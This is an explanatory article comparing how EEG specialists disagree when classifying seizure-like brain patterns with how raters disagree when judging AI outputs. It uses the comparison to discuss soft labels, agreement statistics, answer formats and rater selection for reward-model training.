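# Soft labels from rater disagreement: what EEG scoring suggests for human feedback on AI outputs

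## EEG pattern scoring, ratings of AI outputs, and soft labels

A soft label is a training target for a machine-learning model that gives each possible answer a probability, while a hard label names only one answer. The choice between them arises whenever several people judge the same item and disagree. Neurologists who read electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, often disagree about what an ambiguous stretch of recording shows, and researchers train classifiers on their votes. People who judge AI systems' answers also disagree, and developers use their judgements in further training. EEG researchers have measured disagreement among specialists in unusual detail, so their work is a reasonable place to look for guidance on AI feedback.

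### What an EEG reader sees

To record an EEG, a technician places electrodes on the scalp in a standard layout, and a machine measures the tiny voltage differences between them. The recording appears as a stack of wavy lines, one per channel, with time running from left to right. Clinicians read these lines mainly by eye. They look at how fast the waves repeat, how sharp they are, which side of the head they come from and whether they change over time.

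In the studies most relevant here, raters judge ten-second segments of EEG. *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023) describes a classifier developed from 124 raters' votes on 50,697 segments. Each segment had 16 channels sampled 200 times a second, or 32,000 voltage readings in all. Ten seconds is little information for someone who may normally scroll through hours of recording, so researchers usually supply some context. Kong, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating crowdsourcing for ICU EEG annotation*, put a ten-minute spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time, next to the ten-second trace. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), raters labelled the middle ten seconds of a fifty-second stretch.

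The setting is mostly critical care. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024) explains that most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions or only subtle movements, so an EEG may be the only way for doctors to find them. Some repetitive EEG patterns fall between clear seizures and clearly harmless activity, with no sharp boundary between them and seizures. Specialists call the whole range, seizures included, the ictal-interictal-injury continuum (IIIC), where "ictal" means "during a seizure".

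Raters sort each segment into one of six classes. Four of them combine a type of pattern (periodic discharges or rhythmic delta activity) with where it appears (generalized or lateralized). *American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's Standardized Critical Care EEG Terminology* (Hirsch, Fong and colleagues, 2021) defines these terms. A periodic discharge is a brief waveform that recurs at nearly regular intervals, with a visible gap before the next one. Rhythmic delta activity is a slow wave, 0.5 to 4 cycles a second, that repeats with no gap. Either pattern must run for at least six cycles to count. A pattern is generalized if it appears on both sides of the head at the same time and with similar strength. It is lateralized if it appears on only one side, or if it is stronger or earlier on one side more than 80 percent of the time.

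| Class | What the trace shows | Classes it blurs into |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | More than 2.5 discharges a second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern of that length that clearly evolves | LPD, GPD, LRDA |
| Lateralized periodic discharges (LPD) | Repeated discharges with gaps, on or favouring one side | Seizure, GPD, LRDA |
| Generalized periodic discharges (GPD) | Repeated discharges with gaps, on both sides together | Seizure, LPD, GRDA |
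| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity (LRDA) | Slow waves without gaps, on or favouring one side | Seizure, LPD, GRDA |
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity (GRDA) | Slow waves without gaps, on both sides together | Seizure, GPD, LRDA, other |
| Other | Everything else, including normal EEG, sleep patterns and muscle artefact | All five |

The last column follows *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity*, which lists the pairs of classes whose borders are "blurry". Some of the blur comes from the definitions. A steady train of periodic discharges counts as a seizure at 26 discharges in ten seconds, but as a milder class at 25. Hirsch and colleagues call the ten-second minimum "clearly an arbitrary cutoff" and kept it because opinion on dropping it was almost evenly divided.

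The class matters for the patient. Bitar and colleagues associate LPD, GPD and LRDA with a higher risk of seizures, but generally not GRDA. Doctors sometimes treat these patterns with anti-seizure drugs even when no definite seizure is visible, although they lack evidence that the treatment improves outcomes.

EEG readers also do a separate, simpler task, in which they judge yes or no whether a single wave is an interictal epileptiform discharge. The brains of many people with epilepsy produce these brief discharges between seizures. They include spikes, which last 20 to 70 milliseconds, and sharp waves, which last up to 200. Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, list six criteria for recognising a discharge, including a pointed and lopsided shape, a slow wave that follows it, and a spread across the scalp that suggests a source in the brain. Normal sleep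 waves and electrical noise from the muscles, eyes or heart can look much the same. Mistaking a normal wave for a discharge may lead to unnecessary treatment that takes years to undo, and Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues consider this mistake more common and more troublesome than missing a case of epilepsy.

In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (2020), Jing, Herlopian and colleagues had eight specialists vote on 13,262 candidate waves. Each wave therefore received between zero and eight yes votes, which is about the simplest way to measure disagreement.

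### How people label AI outputs

Developers of language models usually collect human judgements as comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters can also score a single answer, for instance from 1 to 5, or say how strongly they prefer one answer to another. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers on some early projects offered raters eight levels of preference but still reduced the result to a binary signal before training on it. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing the top-scored answer to a prompt with a random lower-scored one and treating the top answer as the preferred one.

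For safety work, raters mark a prompt or an answer as harmful, or rate its harmfulness on a scale, and the developer may then use the majority's judgment as the label. This kind of rating is the closest to the yes-or-no task in EEG, because there is one category and each rater has to decide where that category begins.

Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers fit the reward model to the raters' comparisons so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one over the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring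 answers. An error in the labels can therefore affect far more answers than the raters saw.

### One item, two labels

Suppose ten experts look at one EEG segment. Six vote for seizure, three for LPD and one for "other". The soft label is each class's share of the votes, which in the order of the table above is (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.1). The hard label is "seizure", which a computer stores as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* defines both labels this way. *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage* (2025), which describes a more recent EEG model, calculates soft labels the same way.

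The consensus label is the class with the most votes, even if it lacks a majority. Four votes out of ten are enough if no other class gets more than three. Kong and colleagues broke ties in a fixed order that put seizure first. The resulting hard label doesn't show whether all ten experts agreed, the votes split six to three to one, or a tie-break decided the class.

The same arithmetic works for AI feedback. If seven out of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, the soft label is (0.7, 0.3) and the hard label is "A". A developer could also record (0.7, 0.3) when a single rater calls A "slightly better", but those numbers would then represent one person's weak preference rather than a split among raters.

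### Measuring agreement and mismatch

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer. Ten raters form 45 pairs. In the example, the six raters who voted seizure form 15 agreeing pairs and the three who voted LPD form 3, so agreement on the segment is 18 out of 45, or 40 percent. Studies usually calculate percent agreement for each pair of raters over the segments both scored, then average across pairs.

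Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and kappa takes the luck out:

κ = (PA − PC) / (1 − PC)

Here PA is the observed agreement and PC is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who guess at random among six equally popular classes match one time in six, so a study with 40 percent agreement on such a task would have a kappa of (0.40 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.28. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Statisticians can estimate PC in several ways, and Jing and colleagues used Gwet's for the yes-or-no task, where chance alone produces a match nearly half the time. Raw agreement is therefore hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of answers. *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports 52 percent agreement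 on the six classes, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.42. The same 52 percent on an evenly balanced yes-or-no task would give a kappa near 0.

Entropy measures how spread out a single soft label is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the classes, in bits, where *p* is the probability of each class. With six classes, entropy ranges from 0 for unanimous votes to 2.58 for an even split. The example has an entropy of 1.30 bits.

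The remaining two measures compare a label with a model's prediction. Cross-entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *q* over the classes, where *p* is the label's probability for a class and *q* is the model's. It grows as the model puts less probability on classes that received votes. KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the label's own entropy, so it is zero when the prediction and label match. Suppose a confident model predicts 0.9 for seizure, 0.05 for LPD and 0.05 for "other", while another reproduces the vote shares exactly.

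| Prediction | Cross-entropy with the hard label | Cross-entropy with the soft label | KL divergence from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.9, 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0.05) | 0.15 | 1.82 | 0.52 |
| Same as the votes (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0.74 | 1.30 | 0 |

Lower is better in every column. The two labels rank the predictions in opposite order, so training on the hard label favours the confident model, while training on the soft label favours the one that matches the experts' uncertainty. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence here, because the two differ only by the label's own entropy, which the model cannot change.

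### When a split vote is information

Whether a model should reproduce the raters' doubt depends on what caused it. If the discharges in the example segment run at about 2.5 a second, the segment lies on the border between seizure and LPD. Ten new experts would probably split in much the same way, so the 0.3 for LPD reflects real ambiguity in the recording. But if the three experts who voted for LPD were tired and would have voted for seizure the next morning, the 0.3 is an error, and a model trained on it would learn that error. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as who the raters were, how they voted on other items, and whether they give the same answer when they score the same item again.

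AI feedback poses the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that a rater who picks answer A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they also point out that some answers reflect no preference at all, as when someone rates a routine greeting only because the task requires a rating. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority's verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, so bad votes can distort hard labels too.

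No published study appears to have directly tested whether findings about EEG readers hold for people who rate AI outputs. Some claims below rest on measurements of EEG readers, and others on measurements of these raters. Applying a finding about EEG readers to people who rate AI outputs is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two jobs are on the point in question.

An EEG pattern has a physical cause. The voltages are recorded, so a second reader can count the discharges again, and the patient's response may also bear on the answer. Under the definitions of Hirsch and colleagues, a pattern counts as a type of seizure if both the recording and the patient improve after an anti-seizure drug. A preference between two poems, or between two ways of declining a request, may have no fact behind it beyond what the rater reports. But EEG classes rest partly on convention, as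 the ten-second rule shows, and some judgements of AI outputs can be checked, such as whether a program runs or a date is right. The EEG evidence probably applies best to these checkable judgements, and its application to matters of taste or value is much less certain.

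## Defining the categories and the answers raters may give

EEG classes rest partly on convention, so their definitions influence how often raters disagree. If raters may name only one class, a rater who is torn between two cannot record that doubt. Designers choose both the definitions and the permitted answers before anyone votes, and both choices affect the soft label.

### Which EEG classes overlap

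The four rhythmic and periodic classes form a two-by-two grid of waveform and location. *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* lists blurred borders among these four only between classes that share a waveform or a location. LPD blurs into GPD, which has the same waveform in a different location, and into LRDA, which has a different waveform in the same location. LPD and GRDA differ in both respects, as do GPD and LRDA, and the paper lists no blurred border for either pair.

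Each border inside the grid is therefore a single cutoff on something that varies by degrees. To choose between LPD and GPD, for instance, a rater may have to judge whether the discharges are stronger or earlier on one side of the head more than 80 percent of the time. If the true figure is close to 80 percent, two careful raters who know the definition can still disagree. The borders between seizure and neighbouring categories depend on how fast the discharges come and whether the pattern evolves, which also vary by degrees.

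"Other" overlaps with every class because it is defined only by what it excludes. Kong and colleagues put even epileptiform discharges there if they don't meet the criteria for a named class. A rater who counts five cycles of a periodic pattern, one fewer than the minimum, should strictly label it "other", the same label given to a healthy person's sleep EEG.

The compilers based the list of borders on their judgement, not on measurement. They made it for their classifier, SPaRCNet, which gives each class a probability but must output only one. If the two most probable classes have close enough probabilities, the compilers' rule can choose the second, but only if the list includes a border from the first to the second. This is why the list is not symmetric. For example, the rule can change "other" to seizure but not seizure to "other". It allows 21 of the 30 possible switches.

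Instructions can remove some of the overlap. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, raters had to give a recording partly hidden by artefact one of the five named labels if they could still make out that pattern. Without this rule, some would probably have chosen "other" because of the artefact, and the votes would have split over how to do the task rather than what the EEG showed.

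### How often experts agree

Kong and colleagues report that, among segments with at least ten expert votes, 35.2 percent had a top class with more than 80 percent of the votes. In another 13.1 percent, the top two classes were less than 10 percentage points apart. The remaining 51.7 percent fell in between, as would the example segment with six votes for seizure, three for LPD and one for "other".

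These cutoffs are stricter than they look when a segment has few votes. With ten votes, a class needs nine to pass 80 percent, and the top two classes are less than 10 points apart only if they tie. A segment with five votes for seizure, four for LPD and one for "other" has a gap of exactly 10 points, so it counts as in between. The 13.1 percent therefore leaves out some segments where changing one vote would have tied the top two classes or reversed their order.

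The size of the gap also doesn't show what the experts disagreed about. Suppose five experts label a segment LPD and five label it "other". They probably disagree about whether a half-formed pattern is complete enough to count. If another segment gets five votes for LPD and five for seizure, the experts agree that something abnormal is present but disagree about its name. Both segments have a top share of 50 percent, a gap of zero and an entropy of 1 bit, so only the full vote counts distinguish them. Kong and colleagues' tie-breaking order puts "other" last, so the half-formed pattern would get the hard label LPD, as if it were a clear example.

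Researchers can apply this distinction using data from a 2024 Kaggle contest, which include the number of votes for each of the six classes as well as the consensus label. *Wave2Word* (2026), which describes a model trained on these data, reports that they cover 17,089 recordings from about 1,950 patients.

The spread of votes also depends on which recordings the raters see. The segments behind Kong and colleagues' figures came from a collection meant to cover the full variety of seizure-like patterns. Many recordings in ordinary practice are easier to label. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, reviewers labelled 604 whole recordings, looking mainly for prolonged seizure activity. Most of the reviewers found no epileptiform abnormality in 487 recordings, and only 29, about 5 percent, had no clear majority label. Agreement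 among the five reviewers who read every file was 0.67 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. That figure excludes the recordings without a majority, so agreement on the whole set was probably a little lower.

In AI feedback also, a rating task filled with borderline prompts will probably produce more split votes than one sampled from ordinary conversations, even with the same raters and instructions.

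### Whether written criteria help

If vague definitions cause disagreement, stricter ones should reduce it. Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on the yes-or-no task in *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*. The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN) publishes six criteria for recognising a discharge and recommends that a wave meet at least four. Nine experts judged 200 candidate waves by eye, then judged them again with the criteria at least 30 days later, without being told that the waves were the same. In the second round, they ticked which criteria each wave met before giving their verdict, but they could ignore the count.

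Half of the waves came from an earlier collection that at least 12 experts had rated. Yuan and colleagues chose 20 that few experts had called epileptiform, 20 that nearly all had, and 60 in between. The other half came from patients whose attacks doctors had recorded in an epilepsy monitoring unit, so the patient's diagnosis determined the correct answer instead of a vote.

Agreement and accuracy hardly changed, with an AC1 of 0.48 without the criteria and 0.47 with them. Yuan and colleagues also placed each expert on a scale from −100, for a rater who never says yes, to 100, for one who always does, with 0 matching the earlier experts' votes. The experts became stricter with the criteria, and their median fell from 0 to −29. Their typical distance from 0, in either direction, went from 35.5 to 30.0, but this change was not significant, so the criteria did not clearly bring them closer to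 the earlier votes.

One reason may be that the experts disagreed about which criteria each wave met. Agreement was moderate on whether a wave had a pointed shape and whether a slow wave followed it, and only fair on the other four criteria. The typical expert's verdict departed from the four-criteria rule on only 7 of the 200 waves, so most of the disagreement over verdicts came from disagreement over the criteria. Some experts may also have decided on a verdict first and then marked the criteria to match.

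Yuan and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the number of ticks had decided every answer. On the waves from the earlier collection, a cutoff of four criteria gave an AC1 of 0.28, and a cutoff of five gave 0.60. A strict cutoff can raise agreement simply by making "yes" rare, so this large gain may not mean that the answers improved. A rule that no wave could pass, for example, would produce perfect agreement and miss every discharge. The stricter cutoff made almost no difference on the waves from the monitoring unit (0.60 and 0.59), and answers based on the tick count were no more accurate than the experts' own.

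The experiment is a limited test of written definitions because all nine experts knew the criteria beforehand and may have used them in the first round without ticking boxes. The round with the criteria always came second, and most of the experts skipped the training videos. The result therefore shows little benefit from adding a checklist for people who already share a definition. Raters of AI outputs often have no shared training, so a written definition of "harmful" could help them more. But splitting the question into six smaller ones won't help much if raters disagree just as often about the parts, which is a reason to measure agreement on each part before using the total.

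### Grading instead of classifying

Designers can also replace classes with a graded score. The Visual EEG Confusion Assessment Method-Severity (VE-CAM-S) measures how severe a patient's encephalopathy, or general brain dysfunction, appears on the EEG. Raters record which features are present, and some features count more than others. In *Inter-Rater Reliability of EEG-Based Encephalopathy Grading*, Tesh, Zahoor and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts to check 32 fifteen-second samples for the scale's 16 features and 13 additional ones. The median correlation between each expert's scores and a three-expert consensus was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1.

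That number isn't comparable with the 0.48 that Yuan and colleagues found between experts, because Tesh and colleagues compared experts with a reference. Raters usually agree more with a consensus than with each other. In the 30-expert study of the six classes, Jing and colleagues found 65 percent agreement with the group consensus, against 52 percent between pairs of experts.

Grading also still requires smaller yes-or-no decisions. The experts in the VE-CAM-S study often missed some features, including the posterior dominant rhythm (the main rhythm of a relaxed, awake brain), which they found in only half of the samples that had it. Because the score is a sum, missing a feature with a low weight changes the total only slightly. The largest errors came from features with high weights, and Tesh and colleagues suggest breaking those features into smaller parts and giving raters a sheet of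 scored examples.

A severity scale suits harm ratings better than a choice between unrelated classes, because harm comes in degrees. Raters could record that an answer is mildly harmful without deciding whether mild harm is enough for a "yes". The developer would still need a cutoff if the product has to block or allow the answer, but could set it once for all raters.

### When more than one answer is right

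Even a single rater can think two answers are right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the item lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define a word such as "toxic". Most rating tasks still require one answer, which is called forced choice. The alternative is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these answers a response set.

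The two formats can produce quite different labels. Suppose raters judge whether a comment is toxic. Twenty percent think only "yes" is reasonable, 50 percent think only "no" is, and 30 percent think either would do. Under forced choice, the share of yes votes is

P(yes) = *a* + *f* × *c*

When raters must choose one answer, the expected share of "yes" votes is *a* + *fc*, where *a* is the share of raters who accept only "yes", *c* is the share who accept both answers, and *f* is the chance that someone who accepts both picks "yes". If *a* is 0.20, *c* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.5, the expected share is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 35 percent, although 50 percent of raters consider "yes" a reasonable answer. A platform that wants to remove any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic would therefore keep this one if it used only the forced-choice votes.

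The platform can't infer *a*, *f* and *c* from the 35 percent, because many combinations of them produce it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes reveal the underlying response sets only if the task gives raters a distinct answer for every set of answers they might consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

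Suppose ten raters compare two AI answers that politely decline a request, and every rater finds both acceptable and has no preference. If they have to pick one, they may split evenly, which gives a soft label of (0.5, 0.5). The table compares this case with others, assuming that raters with no preference split evenly when forced to choose.

| What the ten raters think | Forced choice | Choice with a tie option | Marking every acceptable answer |
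|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers are acceptable and equally good | A 5, B 5 | Tie 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| Five accept only A, five accept only B | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| Both answers are unacceptable and equally bad | A 5, B 5 | Tie 10 | A 0, B 0 |
| Both answers are acceptable, but A is better | A 10 | A 10 | A 10, B 10 |

Forced choice gives the same label when all raters agree that both answers are fine, when all agree that both are bad, and when they sharply disagree. A tie option distinguishes the disagreement from the other two cases but doesn't show whether the tied answers were good or bad. Having raters mark every acceptable answer does show that, but it loses the preference in the last row. A developer who wants to distinguish all four cases has to ask raters both which answer they prefer, with a tie option, and which answers are acceptable.

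The assumption of an even split may also be wrong. If raters with no preference tend to pick whichever answer appears first, *f* might be 0.9. The soft label would then be (0.9, 0.1), which looks like a strong preference although nobody has one. Showing the answers in random order would bring the average back to an even split, but the label still wouldn't show that the raters had no preference.

### How often raters accept several answers

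In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty people in Malaysia judged AI answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable. Counting each participant's judgments on a prompt as one case, there were 321 cases. Participants accepted more than one answer in 225 cases (70 percent), exactly one in 90 and none in 6.

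Chua and colleagues emphasise that in 79 percent of prompts, at least two answers had the support of two or more of the three participants. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the rest. The answer in position C was the top answer in only 14 prompts but had majority support in 73.

The 79 percent is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The high acceptance rate is therefore enough to explain the result, which doesn't show that participants agreed on which answers to accept. Chua and colleagues also report that participants who accepted more answers matched the majority about as often as the others. But 72 percent of the answers had majority support, so even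 participants who accepted answers carelessly would usually have matched the majority.

The participants' behaviour is more informative. They usually accepted more than one answer when the format allowed it, which a forced choice would have hidden. The rate would probably be lower elsewhere, because Chua and colleagues wrote prompts on which Malaysians might reasonably differ and told participants that no single answer was correct. They never asked participants to choose one answer, so the study can't show which one those who accepted several would have chosen.

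### What forced choice costs

Developers often let a language model judge other models' outputs, and they choose the judge that agrees best with human raters. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform as much as 31 percent worse than one chosen with response sets.

This happened because judges differ in how they resolve their own doubt. Guerdan and colleagues gave the models both formats and estimated how often a model that had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. On a summary-fluency task, the estimates ranged from 10 to 53 percent. Two judges with the same view of an item can therefore give different forced answers, and one will look worse even though they agree.

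The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human side of the comparison under a range of assumptions about which other answers those people would have accepted. The experiments show how large the damage could be if people resemble the models in this respect, but not how often people really accept both answers.

Soft labels reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Among the measures that need only forced-choice ratings, selecting judges by KL divergence from the human vote shares to the judge's tended to give the best results. It worked nearly as well as using response sets, as long as fewer than about 20 to 30 percent of the people who gave a negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Measures based on hard labels did worse even when that percentage was low. Keeping the vote shares is worthwhile with forced-choice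 data, but it can't recover answers that raters weren't allowed to give.

### Choosing the answer options

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "maybe" for single answers and a "tie" for comparisons. An undefined "unsure" would mix different things under one label, much as "other" does in EEG scoring. It could mean that both answers are reasonable, that the rater lacks the knowledge to judge, or that the rater wants to move on. A developer could instead offer "both are reasonable" and "I don't know enough to judge" as separate options, and leave the second out of the soft label.

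Response sets take more effort from raters, so collecting them for every item may cost too much. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both a response set and a forced choice for a small sample, and using it to estimate how raters choose a single answer when in doubt. In their simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating worked almost as well as response sets for the whole collection. The estimate relies on raters resolving doubt in the same way on every item of a task, which may not hold if, for example, they lean towards "harmful" on medical questions and towards "harmless" on jokes.

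Raters in the six-class EEG studies also had to give one label, and participants in Kong and colleagues' contest could not skip a question. The definitions allow a segment only one class, so if an EEG reader could mark both seizure and LPD, doing so would mean they couldn't tell which was correct. But two AI answers that decline a request in different ways can both be acceptable, and a rater who marks both may have no doubt. For judgements with one correct answer, such as whether a date is right, a developer would learn more by asking raters how confident they are. Letting raters mark every acceptable answer suits questions that can have several good answers.

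## Choosing the raters and the number of votes per item

After choosing the answer options, a developer has to decide who will vote and how many votes each item needs. How much raters disagree depends on who they are and what they are judging. A study of one group doing one task can't separate these two effects, so it helps to compare four cases: specialists reading EEGs, a crowd reading EEGs, clinicians judging AI outputs, and general raters judging AI outputs.

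### Experts and a crowd on the same EEGs

In 2021, Kong and colleagues ran a month-long contest in a phone app, where participants sorted ten-second EEG segments into the six classes. Eight participants were experts with at least a year of specialist training. The other 1,534 included 538 medical students, 77 physicians and 480 people who had no listed health profession or didn't state one. Participants gave 478,834 answers in total, including 8,433 from the experts.

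All participants went through a short set of training slides, but nobody had to pass a test. The app immediately showed them whether each answer was right, ranked them on a leaderboard and offered small cash prizes to the best performers. An answer counted as right if it matched the consensus label from an earlier study, in which at least ten experts had voted on the segment.

Individual non-experts matched the consensus label 47 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for individual experts. After Kong and colleagues adjusted for how many questions people had answered, the gap was 22 percentage points. It was smallest for seizures (11 points) and largest for "other" (32 points).

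Kong and colleagues then combined the votes on each segment, giving slightly more weight to people who had done well on a few calibration questions. On these combined votes, the crowd scored 0.70 and the experts 0.68, effectively a tie. When they drew random groups of non-experts, about 20 votes were enough to match the experts and about 30 to overtake them. The tie, however, is between a large crowd and a very small panel. Few of the eight experts had answered any one question, which is probably why they gained almost nothing from combining their votes.

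The crowd scored 6 to 14 points higher than the experts on seizure, GPD, LRDA and GRDA, but 4 points lower on LPD and 17 points lower on "other". Kong and colleagues suggest that non-experts didn't know what belonged in "other" and picked one of the five named patterns instead. If so, this would also have raised the crowd's scores on the named patterns, so part of its lead there may not reflect skill.

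### The right winner with the wrong spread

All of these scores depend only on which class won. Kong and colleagues did not test whether the crowd's votes were spread across the classes in the same way as the experts', which is what matters for a soft label.

Their figures suggest that the crowd's votes were usually more spread out than the experts', since 47 percent of the crowd's answers named the consensus class, compared with 68 percent of the experts'. Suppose 90 percent of experts would call a segment a seizure, but only 50 percent of non-experts would, with the rest scattered over the other classes. Thirty crowd votes would almost certainly produce the correct hard label, but the soft label would make a clear seizure look doubtful. More crowd votes would only measure the 50 percent more precisely.

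Accuracy rose only slightly with the number of questions answered, so Kong and colleagues consider the learning effect small. But every participant received instant feedback, so we can't tell from the contest how well the crowd would have done without it. A developer who has no consensus labels yet can't give raters such feedback or weight their votes by accuracy.

People with partial training may also differ from specialists in how readily they say yes. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) compared eight technologists, who had at least three years of training, with five certified specialists on 1,528 recordings. The two groups agreed on whether a seizure was present in 97 percent of recordings, but mainly because seizures were rare. The technologists reported seizures in 37 recordings, of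 which the specialists confirmed only 13, and missed 20 of the 33 recordings in which the specialists saw a seizure.

Agreement on interictal discharges was lower, at 78 percent. The technologists reported them in 537 recordings and the specialists in 344, which suggests that the technologists had a lower threshold. A soft label that pooled both groups would therefore contain more yes votes than one from specialists alone, and its value would depend on how many of each group voted.

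### Clinicians judging AI outputs

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions. For the benchmark, physicians marked whether an AI answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

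Borgohain and Mariathas also quote the HealthBench paper's own range for agreement between physicians, 55 to 75 percent. This range is probably lower because it comes from a score that weights the rarer "not met" grades as heavily as the "met" grades.

After correcting for chance, physicians grading an AI answer against a written criterion seem to disagree about as much as specialists classifying ambiguous EEGs. About 78 percent of physician pairs agreed, compared with 52 percent for EEG experts on the six classes. But the physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65 percent agreement. Their kappa is about 0.38, close to the EEG experts' 0.42.

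Choosing different physicians would probably have made little difference. The grading physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded.

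The information in the question mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 percent when it had neither problem. When the prompt was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they split on only 13.4 percent. Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would help but most of the disagreement would remain.

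Later studies show how much agreement depends on the task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected physicians' scores of answers by AI models and clinicians. Two physicians gave the same score 95 percent of the time on one set of treatment decisions, but 67 percent on a set of diagnostic cases scored on a 19-point scale. Some of that gap comes from the longer scale.

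A better comparison keeps the raters the same and changes only what they judge. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to judge whether AI answers to exam-style questions were correct and how difficult each question was. The physicians could see a reference answer and did not discuss their ratings. Their average kappa was 0.61 for correctness, while a similar chance-corrected measure was only 0.21 for difficulty. The reference answer gave them a shared standard for correctness, but they had nothing comparable for difficulty.

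Detailed criteria can raise agreement further, but more for some parts of an answer than for others. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians who graded AI answers against detailed criteria had an average kappa of 0.81 with a reference based on their colleagues' grades. For criteria about whether the answer applied medical evidence properly, individual physicians' kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69. How closely physicians agree therefore depends on what they are judging, and hiring better-qualified raters will not produce agreement on a question that has no shared standard.

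### General raters judging AI outputs

The people who give human feedback can have very different preparation. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, required candidates to rate sample answers and complete a calibration phase. Only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels could continue. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used a pilot study to choose three people from an online recruitment platform for their quality and self-consistency, and paid them about $18 an hour. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which tests language models' judgements of documents, paid 46 contractors with a degree in the subject $35 an hour.

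The time spent on each item also varies. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each made 3,600 judgements in about six hours for a $75 gift card, which is about six seconds per judgement and $12.50 an hour. The students agreed closely, but they only had to check short answers against known correct ones.

Comparing two full answers takes much longer. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a public collection of more than 40,000 comparisons, the average item has about 6,000 characters of conversation and answers. Reading that much would take roughly four minutes, so six seconds would be far too short to form a considered preference.

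Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the *HelpSteer3-Preference* collection with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a short reason for their choice.

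Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, far higher than any EEG figure, but they calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. They kept only the three votes that agreed best on each item, then dropped items where even those three differed by more than two points. Five votes of −3, −2, −2, 2 and 3 would become −3, −2 and −2. The item would enter the collection as near-unanimous support for the first answer, even though two of the five raters strongly preferred the second. A developer therefore can't use the 0.89 to estimate how often such raters disagree.

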